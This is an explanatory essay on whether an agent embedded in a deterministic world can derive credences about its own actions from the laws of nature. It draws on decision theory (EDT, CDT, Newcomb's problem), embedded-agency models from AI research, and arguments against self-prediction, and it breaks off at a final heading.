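# Can an agent inside the world deduce credences about its own actions from the laws of nature?

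## What is being asked, and which credences are at stake?

Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix the state of the world at every other time. People are part of the world, so if determinism is true, the laws and the state of the world long before a person's birth fix what she will do this afternoon. Someone who believes in a particular set of deterministic laws therefore has beliefs that bear on her next action, even while she is still choosing it. Philosophers disagree about whether she can turn those beliefs into a probability that she will act one way rather than another, whether such a probability would mean anything to her while she chooses, and whether she would have any use for it.

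Suppose Ruth is about to either raise her hand or keep it down, and she hasn't decided which. Good evidence has made her confident that a deterministic theory, such as a deterministic formulation of Newtonian mechanics, holds without exception. She believes her own brain and arm obey its laws like all other matter. How probable should she think it is that she will raise her hand, and can she deduce the answer from her physics? Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, builds two decision problems around a similar raised hand, with something at stake in each, but this example leaves out the stakes for now.

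We can ask about Ruth's credences without settling whether she is free if determinism is true. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed assumes only that if a person in Ruth's position acts freely, a theory of rational choice should have advice for her. This is easy to grant, because Ruth has to do something with her hand and can think about what to do.

### Ruth's place in the world, and her degrees of belief

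Ruth is an embedded agent, meaning that she is a physical part of the world she reasons about and that the same laws govern both. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, contrasts Alexei, a man who plays a video game, with Emmy, a robot who lives inside her environment. Alexei can hold the entire game in his mind as a function from button presses to pixels, and he looks for the presses with the best results. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. For Emmy, the action she will take is one more fact about the environment she is trying to understand. Ruth is in Emmy's position, so when she asks what the laws imply about the room, she is also asking what they imply about her own arm.

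Ruth's confidence in her physics comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and P(X) is the credence in a proposition X. A rational person's credences obey the ordinary rules of probability. We can think of a proposition as a set of possible worlds, each a complete way for things to be from the beginning of history to the end. Ruth's P(X) is then the share of her total confidence that she gives to worlds where X is true. An act credence is an agent's credence that she will take a given option among those she is now choosing between. For example, while Ruth is deciding whether to raise her hand, her credence that she will raise it is an act credence.

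People who deliberate also ask what to expect on the supposition that they do this or that. Write P_A(X) for a suppositional credence: the credence in X on the supposition that the agent takes option A. There is more than one way to suppose. The most familiar is conditional credence,

P(X|A) = P(X & A) / P(A), provided P(A) is greater than 0,

which measures how likely X looks once A counts as evidence. Another way is to ask what A would bring about, leaving alone whatever A cannot influence. Two theories of rational choice divide over which of these a chooser needs.

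Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the option on condition of which she expects the best outcome. If the letter S runs over the relevant states of the world and u gives the value of each outcome, the value of an option is

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) · u(A & S).

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to choose the option she expects to cause the best outcome, holding fixed what she cannot influence. In the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, one of several that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* surveys, the formula is

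U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A & K),

where each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Her choice has no influence over which K is true, so she gives each K the same weight whichever option she is considering. Elga treats both theories as members of one family. In each, the value of an option is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by P_A, and the theories differ only in how they suppose A.

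The standard example of their disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and the opaque box holds the million only if the predictor forecast that she would take it alone.

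Suppose she thinks the forecast is 99% likely to be right whichever way she chooses, and cares only about dollars. The EDT formula gives 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking one box and 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 for taking both, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. A causal decision theorist reasons that the million is either already there or not. If p is her credence that it is there, one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, so she takes both whatever p is.

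Every conditional credence in the EDT formula has P(A) as its denominator, at least when conditional credence is the ratio above, while the weights in the CDT formula have no such denominator. The Encyclopedia reports that James Joyce, a defender of CDT, used this difference to argue that CDT need not assign any probabilities to an agent's own acts.

### A law, an act and the first moment of 1900

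Three propositions describe Ruth's situation precisely. Let D, the law hypothesis, be the proposition that her particular set of deterministic laws holds without exception. Elga includes the word "exceptionless" because some philosophers have held that a deterministic law can still be a law even if a few events violate it. Let A be the proposition that Ruth raises her hand. Let H, the past hypothesis, be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900 was one that, together with D, entails A.

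"Entails" here is a relation between sets of worlds. The 1900 state and D entail A if Ruth raises her hand in every possible world that has that state and obeys those laws, even if nobody can write down the derivation. Ahmed doubts that anybody could, because a physical description of the distant past would mention things like the distribution of gravitational and electromagnetic potential and would contain no sentences about hands, so he defines determination through possible worlds.

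H is a proposition only about 1900, even though its definition mentions D and a hand. By Ahmed's test, a proposition is about a time if it never differs in truth value between two worlds that are perfect duplicates at that time. H passes this test because the laws in D serve only to sort possible 1900 states by whether they lead to a raised hand. H is true if the world's actual state in 1900 was one that leads to a raised hand under D.

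H therefore leaves open whether D is true. At the first moment of 1900, a world with quite different laws could match, particle for particle, some D-world in which Ruth raises her hand. H is true in that world, but history may run differently there after 1900, and Ruth may keep her hand down or never be born. Ahmed makes the same observation about a close relative of H, using a single electron. If an electron was in a certain state long ago, and that is enough, given the laws, for the hand movement, then the proposition is true in every world where the electron was in that state, whatever became of the person.

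Two other sentences sound like H but mean something different. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, takes them from different presentations of Ahmed's argument. Adapted to Ruth, the first says that the past is such as to cause her to raise her hand. This is true only if she raises it, so she can make it false by keeping her hand down, and it is not a proposition about the past alone. The second says that the past together with the true laws, *whatever they may be*, entails that she raises her hand. On its most natural reading, this is also false whenever she keeps her hand down. H refers to a specific set of laws without implying that they are true, so keeping her hand down would not by itself make H false. Schwarz suggests that such a proposition would ideally be stated without mentioning laws, by listing all the qualifying past states, although no one could write that list.

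A and H are thus different propositions about different centuries, but in any world where D is true, they are either both true or both false. If D is true and Ruth raises her hand, the world's state in 1900 and the laws fix everything afterwards, so she raises her hand in every D-world with the same 1900 state, which is what H requires. Conversely, if D and H are both true, the 1900 state and D together entail that she raises her hand, so she does. Elga marks the combinations where D is true but only one of A and H is true as empty.

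| | D true, H true | D true, H false | D false, H true | D false, H false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth raises her hand (A) | possible | impossible | possible | possible |
| Ruth keeps it down (not A) | impossible | possible | possible | possible |

The two impossible cells are a problem for anyone who tries to hold fixed everything outside her influence. Ruth cannot influence the state of the world in 1900 or the laws. But as Schwarz (2014) points out in *Decision-making under determinism*, she cannot hold both fixed and still vary her choice. Ahmed and Elga base their arguments against CDT on that fact.

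The table also constrains Ruth's credences directly. Since A and H are true in exactly the same D-worlds, she must give them the same credence conditional on D:

P(A|D) = P(H|D).

Her unconditional credences in A and H can differ, but only through worlds where one of the two is true and the other false. D is false in all of those worlds, and Ruth gives the worlds where D is false a total credence of 1 − P(D). Hence

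|P(A) − P(H)| ≤ 1 − P(D).

Suppose she has credence 0.9 in her physics, so P(D) = 0.9, and credence 0.5 in H. Then her credence that she will raise her hand must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. It is 0.6 if all of her 0.1 credence that D is false goes to worlds where H is false and she raises her hand anyway, and 0.4 if all of it goes to worlds where H is true and she keeps her hand down. If she also regards D and H as independent, so that learning D would leave her credence in H at 0.5, the range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55.

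The bound tightens as her confidence in the law grows. If P(H) = 0.5, then P(A) can take any value from 0 to 1 when P(D) = 0.5, but must lie between 0.49 and 0.51 when P(D) = 0.99. If she is certain of D, P(A) must equal P(H). So the constraint has force only for someone who is confident of a particular set of laws, not for someone who is only convinced that some deterministic theory must be true.

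An agent with credences in a law and in a fact about the past is therefore already close to having a credence about her act, whether or not she has asked herself what she will do. Hájek makes the general point with an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). A man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has a credence that she will be worried, then to be coherent he must have the same credence that he will go to Iraq. Anyone who denies that he can have a credence about his choice must therefore also deny that he can have one about his wife's worrying. Similarly, if Ruth is certain of D, she cannot have a credence in H, which concerns the world in 1900, and lack one in A. If she is only 0.9 confident of D, she might decline to put a single number on A, but with P(H) at 0.5 she could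 not coherently be open to a number like 0.8.

### Four ways for a credence to be unavailable

Many philosophers deny, for different kinds of reasons, that Ruth could have an answer. The claim that "she has no such credence available" can mean at least four things, which later sections test one by one.

It can mean that she cannot compute the credence. To derive a credence in A from D, Ruth would have to know a great deal about some past state of the world and then work out what follows from it under D, using a brain that is itself a small part of that world. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent contained in her environment must be smaller than it, and so cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. The inequality above doesn't help, because it relates P(A) to P(H), and someone who doesn't know how to sort 1900 states into hand-raising ones and others has no obvious way to arrive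 at P(H) either. Ruth can be certain that the past and the laws fix her action and still have no way to tell which action they fix.

A different objection is that Ruth's credence does not stay correct once she holds it. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse does not affect the moon, but Ruth's credence about her hand is a state of her brain, which controls the hand. Suppose she concludes that she will almost certainly raise it, and this irritates her into keeping it down. Her credence may have accurately described her as she was before she formed it, but forming it changed what she did. This problem could remain even if she had unlimited computing power.

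On a third view, other people can say how likely Ruth is to raise her hand, and so can Ruth an hour beforehand, but the credence has no meaning for her while she is deliberating. This is the exclusion thesis, which Isaac Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, hold that whether the thesis is right depends on what "credence" means. It trivially fails on a broad enough use of the word, but they think it is right on other familiar uses. The mathematics of decision theory does not settle which use to adopt. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, for instance, represents each act by the set of worlds in which the agent chooses it, and the credence function then assigns that set a number as it does any other. Whether a deliberating person has an attitude that the number describes is a further question.

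Finally, an agent's credence about her own action may exist, make sense and be accurate, yet play no role in her choice. In Newcomb's problem, the causal decision theorist has some credence p that the million is in the box, and if she trusts the predictor, p depends on how likely she thinks she is to take one box. But p doesn't affect her decision, because taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead at every value of p. It is less clear whether act credences are irrelevant to choice in general. This matters for the arguments against CDT, since an argument that never uses the agent's act credence cannot fail merely because she lacks one.

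Settling one of these complaints does not settle the others, because a credence can make sense even if the person cannot calculate it or has no use for it.

### Deducing the credence and having it anyway

Ruth can form a credence about whether she will raise her hand without using the laws of nature. Hájek lists ordinary evidence that a person has about her own choices: what she chose in similar situations before, what people like her choose, and a slight inclination one way or the other that she can notice in herself but no onlooker can detect. Suppose Ruth recalls that she has raised her hand nine times out of ten in such situations, and on that basis sets her act credence P(A) at 0.9.

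Coherence then constrains her credences in the opposite direction, from A to H. With P(D) = 0.9 and P(A) = 0.9, the inequality requires her credence in H to be at least 0.8. She has formed a fairly firm opinion about the microscopic state of the world in 1900 by remembering how she usually behaves. This is legitimate, since what happens now can be evidence about what happened earlier. But she has not deduced P(A) from D. The inequality symmetrically limits how far apart her credences in H and A may be, and it does not determine which she should settle first.

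The agent cannot deduce from the law D alone whether she will raise her hand, because in some worlds that obey D her hand goes up and in others it stays at rest. She also needs a credence in H, and her grounds for that credence must not already depend on an opinion about what she will do.

Of the four complaints, only one depends on which of these two routes Ruth takes. If she cannot compute what D yields from the past, she cannot deduce her act credence, but she can still rely on her memory of raising her hand nine times in ten. The other three apply whether she got the credence from habit or from Newton's laws. In either case, holding a credence about her hand might change what the hand does, or the credence might mean nothing to her or be no use to her while she decides.

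## What would an agent need to get from a law to its own action?

To get from a deterministic law to a credence about whether she will raise her hand, Ruth also needs a view about which state the world is in, a rule for picking out hand-raisings in a physical description, a way of telling which body in that description is hers, and enough computing power to run the law forward.

### The derivation

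Write L for a deterministic law (or a complete set of them), E for all of Ruth's evidence, and s for a microstate, a full specification of the physical world at some moment before she acts, down to the position and momentum of every particle. In a world that obeys L, each microstate has exactly one future, and in that future Ruth either raises her hand or doesn't. So

P(A|L,E) = Σ P(s|L,E), summing over the microstates s that L carries into A.

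(If the microstates form a continuum, the sum becomes an integral, but nothing else changes.) Ruth may also be unsure which law is true, in which case she averages over the candidates:

P(A|E) = Σ P(L|E) · P(A|L,E).

If L is Ruth's law hypothesis D and the microstates are states of the world in 1900, the microstates that count towards the sum are exactly those that make H true. The formula is then the equality P(A|D) = P(H|D) with her evidence added. It contributes a list of what she would have to know to calculate the right-hand side without first consulting her opinion about her hand.

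She needs the credences P(s|L,E), which the law doesn't supply, because L determines what follows from each microstate but not how likely each microstate is. Her evidence rules out nearly all microstates, since most possible arrangements of particles contain neither Ruth nor a room. But a vast number remain, and they differ in the relevant details of her nervous system. In statistical mechanics, physicists usually spread probability evenly over the microstates that fit what they can measure about a system such as a gas, and their predictions are accurate. It is much less clear that an even spread gives sensible odds for a brain making a decision.

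Ruth also needs a rule for which physical events count as "I raise my hand." Checking whether her hand rises isn't enough, because it also rises when a friend lifts it or a muscle spasms. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an embedded agent has to reason about itself as one more physical system, made of parts, so Ruth's rule has to identify which events among those parts amount to her doing something.

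Finally, she needs to find herself in the world that L and s describe, which is harder if that world contains copies of her, and she needs to do the calculation with a brain much smaller than the world. According to *Embedded World-Models*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, even a fully detailed model of herself alone would have to be as big as she is.

### Two laws and four microstates

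A small example avoids these difficulties. Ruth has credence 0.7 in a law L1 and 0.3 in a rival law L2. Her evidence rules out all but four microstates, and she thinks these four are equally likely under either law.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (credence 0.7) | hand up | hand up | hand up | hand down |
| L2 (credence 0.3) | hand up | hand down | hand down | hand down |

Three of the four microstates lead to a raised hand under L1 and one does under L2, so P(A|L1) = 0.75 and P(A|L2) = 0.25. Her act credence is

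P(A) = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6.

This deduces an act credence from hypotheses about laws, but the result depends heavily on spreading credence evenly over the microstates. If Ruth gave s4 a credence of 0.7 and the other microstates 0.1 each, the same credences in the same laws would yield P(A) = 0.24.

Now suppose she raises her hand. By Bayes' rule, her credence in L1 should go up:

P(L1|A) = (0.7 × 0.75) / 0.6 = 0.875.

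If she keeps her hand down, it falls to (0.7 × 0.25) / 0.4 = 0.4375. She also learns about the microstate, since raising her hand excludes s4 and keeping it down excludes s1.

### Learning about the laws by choosing

The arithmetic is the same as for any other evidence. If a detector clicks with probability 0.75 under one theory and 0.25 under another, a click favours the first theory by three to one. But Ruth decides whether to raise her hand, and a physicist has no such control over the detector. If she wants L1 to be confirmed, it looks as if she can produce evidence for it whenever she likes.

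Some of the oddness goes away once E includes Ruth's motive. The figures 0.75 and 0.25 are supposed to take into account all of her evidence, including what she knows about her own wishes. If she wants to support L1 so badly that she would raise her hand whichever law were true, then nearly all the microstates that fit her state of mind lead to a raised hand under both laws. P(A|L1,E) and P(A|L2,E) are then almost equal, and her credence in L1 stays close to 0.7. An increase to 0.875 is correct only if the law makes a difference to whether a person in exactly Ruth's frame of mind raises her hand.

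Even if Ruth somehow learned that the microstate is s2, she would still be uncertain whether she will raise her hand. Her hand goes up from s2 under L1 and stays down under L2, so her credence that she will raise it would equal her credence in L1, which is 0.7. Whatever she does will settle which law is true. If both options seem open to her, as they do to most people who deliberate, then it also seems open to her which law will turn out true.

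An online discussion, *Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics*, concerns a similar puzzle. An agent who believes "I will take action A" can falsify it by doing something else, so it supposedly cannot be a law for her. One contributor compares this with a box that holds either an apple or a pear. Someone who believes it holds a pear can also discover she is wrong by looking inside, but looking doesn't change what is in the box. L1 and s2 together imply that Ruth will raise her hand. If her choice is like looking into the box, it reveals which law was true all along, and she can learn from it without paradox, even though choosing doesn't feel like looking into a box to the person making the choice.

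### Actions as evidence about a hidden state

Several artificial intelligence researchers have modeled agents with credences of this kind. These models mostly assume the results of the hard steps in the derivation.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe an agent whose environment has a hidden state s, which holds information about the agent that the agent itself lacks. The hidden state influences both the agent's action a and its next percept e, meaning what it observes after acting. The agent's credences over all three factor as

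P(s,a,e) = P(s) · P(a|s) · P(e|s,a).

The middle factor, P(a|s), is how likely the agent thinks it is to do a if the hidden state is s. Adding up P(s) · P(a|s) over the hidden states therefore gives the agent's credence that it will do a. In this model, an action is both a means to an outcome and evidence about the hidden state. In their example, looking at cat pictures can be a way of putting off work and also a sign that the air in the room is bad.

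Ruth's toy case fits the model if the hidden state is which law is true. When she considers raising her hand, she should weight L1 by P(s|a), which is 0.875, under EDT, and by P(s), which is 0.7, under CDT. The two theories disagree only about acts she hasn't performed yet. When the model is extended to a series of choices, all agents, including those who follow CDT, treat their past actions as evidence about the hidden state. Once Ruth has raised her hand, her credence in L1 should therefore be 0.875 under both theories.

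The model has two shortcomings as a derivation of Ruth's act credence from physics. First, it takes P(a|s) as given, since Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent has received a model of its environment that is accurate in the relevant ways. Second, they require every action to have a positive probability in every hidden state. This works when the hidden state is just the law, but if it also included the exact microstate, determinism would violate the requirement by giving one of Ruth's options probability 1 and the other probability 0.

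This would do little harm to EDT, because P(s|a) is zero for any hidden state s that excludes a, so such states drop out of the sum. CDT keeps them at their full weight P(s), so it also needs a probability for what Ruth would observe if she raised her hand in a state that, by law, leads to her keeping it down. That conditional probability is undefined. Everitt and colleagues openly accept some mismatch between the model and the agent it describes, since the agent follows a deterministic policy while its model of the environment always leaves some doubt about what the agent will do.

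### Finding oneself in a physical hypothesis

Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction* gives a simple example of an agent that reads its action off a description of a world. The agent starts with equal credence in five possible worlds, which might be cellular automata (grids of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule), and then makes an observation. Two of the worlds contain no agents, and a third contains no agent who makes that observation, so it rules out all three and gives each remaining world a credence of 1/2. Each of these two worlds contains exactly one agent who makes the observation, and the two agents take different actions. The agent's credence in each action is therefore 1/2, and once it acts it will know which world it is in. If it follows EDT, it takes the action that goes with the world it prefers.

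Once the agent has sorted the five worlds, though, it has already done the difficult part. A world model contains cells or atoms, while an observation is something like a number or a string of text, and some rule has to connect them. Oesterheld calls this problem "building phenomenological bridges", a name he borrows from Rob Bensinger. Some cases are easy, such as a world that contains only rocks and hence no agents. But he suspects that in general there is no fact of the matter about whether a given physical process implements a given algorithm, because no test could show whether it does.

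In her derivation, Ruth needs the bridge to tell her which microstates lead to her raising her hand and which contain a person with her evidence. Without the second, she can't assign P(s|L,E). Which microstates she counts as containing such a person can change her decision, as another of Oesterheld's examples shows. There are two possible worlds, each with an agent alone in a room with a button. The agents are similar and want the same things. In world 1 the button creates one unit of value, and in world 2 it destroys fifty. You know that the agent in world 1 counts as you. If the agent in world 2 would also count as you, you might be in world 2, and under both EDT and CDT you shouldn't press. If she wouldn't, then the fact that you exist shows that world 2 isn't actual, and pressing is safe.

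Copies also force a change in the formula. Imagine a microstate with two people in separate rooms who both have exactly Ruth's evidence. Their brains differ in ways that neither of them can detect, and under L one of them will raise her hand and the other won't. Ruth could know L and every particle in the world and still not know whether she will raise her hand, because she wouldn't know which of the two she is. Each term in the sum needs an extra factor q(s), her credence, given s, that she is one of the people who raise their hands:

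P(A|L,E) = Σ P(s|L,E) · q(s).

With only one Ruth, q(s) is 0 or 1 and the formula is the same as before. With two, q(s) may be 1/2, and L does not determine its value. Oesterheld notes, but sets aside, the question of whether a world with two such observers deserves more credence than a world with one.

He also considers letting the agent give up searching for itself among the atoms. The agent could add to every world model an imaginary entity that is causally cut off from everything else, pretend to be that entity, and reason from correlations between its choice and events in the physical world. But then it can't rule out a world on the ground that it doesn't exist there, so in the example with one button per world it never presses, even when world 2 very obviously contains nothing like it. The proposal also doesn't give Ruth what she wanted, because the agent relies on correlations where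 she wanted it to rely on the law, and it has to get those correlations from somewhere.

### One mixture for percepts and actions

The most developed of these models lets a single probability distribution predict both what an agent will observe and what it will do. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call the agent's hypotheses universes. A universe λ gives a probability to every sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so it describes the agent along with its surroundings. The agent gives each universe a weight w(λ) and averages over them. After a history h, its credence that its next action will be a is

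ρ(a|h) = Σ w(λ|h) · λ(a|h),

and once it has done a, it revises its weights by

w(λ|h,a) = w(λ|h) · λ(a|h) / ρ(a|h).

With L1 and L2 as the only universes, these equations give Ruth's 0.6 and 0.875 again.

Meulemans and colleagues call ρ(a|h) the agent's self-model. When an agent plans optimally, it conditions on each action in turn, as in evidential decision theory (EDT), and doesn't use its self-model to choose. A simpler agent optimises only its next step and uses the self-model to predict how it will behave after that.

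Their central theorem on prediction states that the agent's forecasts converge on the truth, including its forecasts of its own actions. This requires a condition they call the grain of truth. If ν is the true universe, agent included, there must be a constant C greater than 0 such that

ρ(x) ≥ C · ν(x)

for every finite history x. Having the true universe among the agent's hypotheses, with some positive weight, is enough. For an agent that plans optimally, they add a "grain of uncertainty": ρ must give positive probability to every history and every action, which the agent can ensure by including one universe that behaves at random. Given both conditions, the gap between the predicted and the true probabilities for the entire future shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the history grows. This is a result about the long run. It doesn't imply that the agent's credence about any particular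 early action is any good, and Ruth has only one decision to make.

The grain of truth is also hard to guarantee. The true universe contains the agent, and the agent's behaviour depends on its initial weights, so changing those weights changes the universe they are supposed to cover. The natural choice of hypotheses is every universe whose probabilities are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach them from below without necessarily showing how close it is. The weighted average of these universes is itself one of them, provided the weights are also lower semicomputable. But an agent that plans optimally with that average is not lower semicomputable, so a universe containing it is not among the agent's hypotheses, and the theorem doesn't apply.

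Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem with oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions ordinary programs cannot. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a given machine is to output 1, even when the machine itself consults the oracle. They also introduce a second kind, which answers questions about the mixture ρ. Both exist as mathematical objects, and with either one, the hypotheses of agents of the right sort include the universe that contains them. A reflective oracle allows agents to plan infinitely far ahead. The new kind permits only a limited number of questions per action, so the result covers agents that look a finite number of steps ahead and compute values approximately. Nobody can simply run either construction. For some reflective oracles, a program can converge on the answers in the limit, but it never indicates that it has reached them.

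Even with an oracle, this agent starts from histories already divided into actions and percepts, rather than from physics. Its hypotheses assign probabilities to these histories from one particular agent's point of view, so it never has to locate itself among particles. The encoding of actions and percepts as strings of bits implicitly connects them to physics, and Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions depend on this encoding.

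They do embrace the odd feature of Ruth's example, writing that their agents behave "as if their actions decide which universe they live in". When every hypothesis is a deterministic universe, conditioning on an action eliminates all the universes in which the agent does something else, and the agent picks the action that leaves the universes with the highest expected reward. They don't claim that this choice changes the true universe, which is settled in advance. In the long run, the true universe's predictions match those of the universe the agent seems to have picked.

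### When the law does no work

Ruth could instead rely on her record of raising her hand nine times out of ten in such situations. Suppose she thinks this record is an equally good guide under either law, so that P(A|L1,E) = P(A|L2,E) = 0.9. Her act credence is then 0.9 however she divides her confidence between L1 and L2, and raising her hand leaves her credence in L1 at 0.7. In the toy deduction, by contrast, lowering her credence in L1 from 0.7 to 0.5 lowers P(A) from 0.6 to 0.5. A quick way to check whether an act credence depends on a law is to vary the confidence in that law and see whether the act credence changes.

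Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a formal counterpart of an agent that relies on its own record. It has one set of weights for hypotheses about its policy and another for hypotheses about its environment. It updates the first set only on its actions and the second only on its percepts, so it can learn to predict itself but learns nothing about its environment from its own actions.

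The two routes can also be combined. Ruth's record is part of her evidence E, so in the derivation it should shift credence towards microstates in which her nervous system disposes her to raise her hand. If she could identify those microstates by running L forward, the law would contribute to her credence, but no one can do that for a human brain. She can instead adjust P(s|L,E) until P(A|L,E) is 0.9 for each law, but then the formula only returns the number she put into it.

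### Source code in place of physics

People who work on decision theory for AI disagree about whether an agent should think of itself as a physical object for this purpose. One side argues that even a superintelligent machine couldn't know its own exact physical details, so it is hard to see how to define the consequences of its actions in physical terms. An AI that knows its source code S can apparently define "the consequences of my doing X" as whatever follows logically from the statement that S outputs X.

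Critics reply that this doesn't help people, who don't know their source code. Someone sympathetic to the idea concedes this point. The critics add that nobody needs exact physical self-knowledge to make a decision. A person can ask what to expect if her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to do X, and she needs only a vague notion of that process. The critics consider algorithms just abstractions that people use to describe physical systems.

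The derivation supports the critics on one point. It requires a probability distribution over microstates, which Ruth can have while knowing very few physical details about herself, though she would struggle to justify it and calculate with it. Source code would help an AI with the sorting problem, because a program's outputs are already labelled. But what S outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact, the same under L1 as under L2. Physics matters only for whether the machine runs S and whether its body carries out S's output. Everitt and colleagues warn that the environment might modify an embedded agent's algorithm, so that it doesn't act as it planned. An AI that predicts its action from S has therefore not deduced it from the laws of nature. It also has to find out what S outputs, and if S is the program doing the deliberating, the obvious way to find out is to finish deliberating.

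## Can a system inside a deterministic world work out what it will do?

Once Ruth has decided whether to raise her hand, she will know what she will do. To predict her action before then, she would have to work it out from the laws and some past state of the world. Some arguments that she can't do this concern her limited memory, data and time. Others are purely logical, and their defenders think they would apply even if she had unlimited resources.

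### Memory, data and time

The philosopher Karl Popper published the first well-known arguments against self-prediction in 1950, as part of a case that even classical physics allows indeterminism. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) trace two of his three arguments to a physical predictor's limited resources: it can't fully describe its own describing, and it can't hold enough information about itself to predict itself accurately.

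Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, present the problem as a regress. To predict a machine in full detail from the inside, you have to add a model of the machine to it, along with the processing power to run the model. If the model's output can affect the rest of the machine, the model must also cover these additions, which requires further additions, and so on without end. They conclude that a machine with finitely many states can predict itself only by running.

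Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, reaches a similar conclusion by counting bits. A computer that predicts itself can ignore its individual atoms, because only the values of its bits affect what it computes. But it can't ignore any of the bits, since a single one may decide which branch a program takes. It therefore needs its entire memory to represent its future memory, and has no room left for anything else. It also has to predict each state before reaching it. If its state at any time t represented its state at time 2t, the state at 2t would represent the one at 4t, and so on, so the computer would contain its whole infinite future after a millisecond. Syrakos considers this impossible unless the computer is idle.

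The doubling argument's conclusion is too strong. A finite deterministic machine eventually repeats itself, so its future doesn't contain infinite information. One counterexample is an eight-bit counter that starts at zero and adds one every second. It behaves so regularly that you can find its state at twice the current time by shifting each binary digit one place to the left. It shows 101 at second 5 and 1010 at second 10. Nobody knows of such a shortcut for a human brain. Still, the arguments about memory only concern complete predictions of complicated systems, and Ruth wants to predict just one thing about herself.

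She would also need data, but nobody can measure the state of the world with perfect precision, and in chaotic systems small errors grow exponentially. Syrakos mentions that meteorologists can't make meaningful forecasts more than about two weeks ahead. But errors need time to grow. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, imagines a device that turns on a green light as long as a lever is within a certain range. Someone with slightly inaccurate measurements could still predict what it will do in the near future.

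Relativity also limits her data. Nothing travels faster than light, so Ruth can only have information about events in her past light cone, the region from which something travelling no faster than light could have reached her by now. Suppose she wants to predict what her hand will do in one second. In that second, influences can arrive from anywhere within 300,000 kilometres, and she can't yet have any information about what is happening in those places now. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller illustrate this with a short story by Larry Niven in which the core of the galaxy has exploded. The deadly radiation travels towards Earth as fast as the light from the explosion, so the sky looks normal until the radiation arrives.

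Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, uses this limit to argue that determinism doesn't make "natural oracles" possible, meaning systems inside the universe that can predict all future events from their knowledge of the past. In special relativity, no one can collect all the facts that determine an event before it happens. Newtonian physics doesn't limit how fast signals can travel, but it has a similar problem. However many bodies Ruth knows about, the laws allow for others whose forces would change the outcome. She would also need to know that nothing else exists, and no collection of particular facts implies that.

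Entailment is a demanding standard, though. Dorst says that by the same reasoning nobody could know that the universe contains no gold cubes heavier than 100 million kilograms. Ruth can't strictly rule out that radiation from an exploding galaxy will reach her before she raises her hand, but she can be almost certain that it won't.

Finally, Ruth has to finish the calculation before she acts. Simulating a few microseconds in the life of a single protein can take days on powerful computers, according to Syrakos. The physicist Seth Lloyd, whose argument Ismael discusses, argues that in general you can't find out what you will decide without doing something at least as complex as simulating the whole decision process. Ismael thinks the real obstacle is that, even if Ruth had a quick and reliable shortcut, she could look at the result and then do the opposite.

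### A device that does the opposite

Donald MacKay, who wrote about the brain and free will, had made a related point in 1960. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of your brain, including what you are about to choose. Believing the description would change your brain, so the description may no longer be accurate. The scientist could allow for this by writing one that will be accurate if you believe it. But it may be inaccurate if you don't, so rejecting it wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. MacKay concluded that your choice is "logically indeterminate" for you until you make it, even if your brain is a deterministic machine.

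The argument is clearer with a counterpredictive device, which does the opposite of any prediction it receives about itself. For example, it outputs 1 when told it will output 0, and 0 when told it will output 1. Rummens and Cuypers assume that the predictor has unlimited memory, infinitely precise information about the initial state of the universe, and the ability to finish any calculation in a finite time.

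1. The predictor has to predict the device's output A, which will be 0 or 1.
2. At a fixed time before the output, it prints its prediction P. The prediction is correct if P = A.
3. Someone reveals P to the device.
4. The device does the opposite, so A = not-P.
5. A correct prediction would therefore require P = not-P, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation.

The device needs neither free will nor an indeterministic universe. Ismael points out that a few lines of code are enough to build the device. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The device then outputs 1, and everybody, including the predictor, can know this in advance. But the predictor can't print 1, because the device would then output 0.

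Some earlier writers thought the outcome depended on whether the predictor or the device calculates faster. If the predictor could keep revising its prediction, it might reach one that the device had no time to respond to. Rummens and Cuypers avoid this problem by fixing the time of the prediction and leaving the device enough time to respond, since a predictor that waits until the device can no longer react is only observing it.

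An observer outside the universe doesn't have this difficulty. He can work out both what the predictor will print (P) and what the device will do (A), and no device can react to his own prediction, because it isn't an event in the universe. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The laws and the initial state already fix P and A. The outside observer has a third quantity, his own prediction, which he can set equal to A. The predictor inside has only P, which is already fixed, so P = A is an extra condition that the world may or may not meet. If the device always followed the prediction, the condition would be met automatically.

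### Why would a perfect predictor have to fail?

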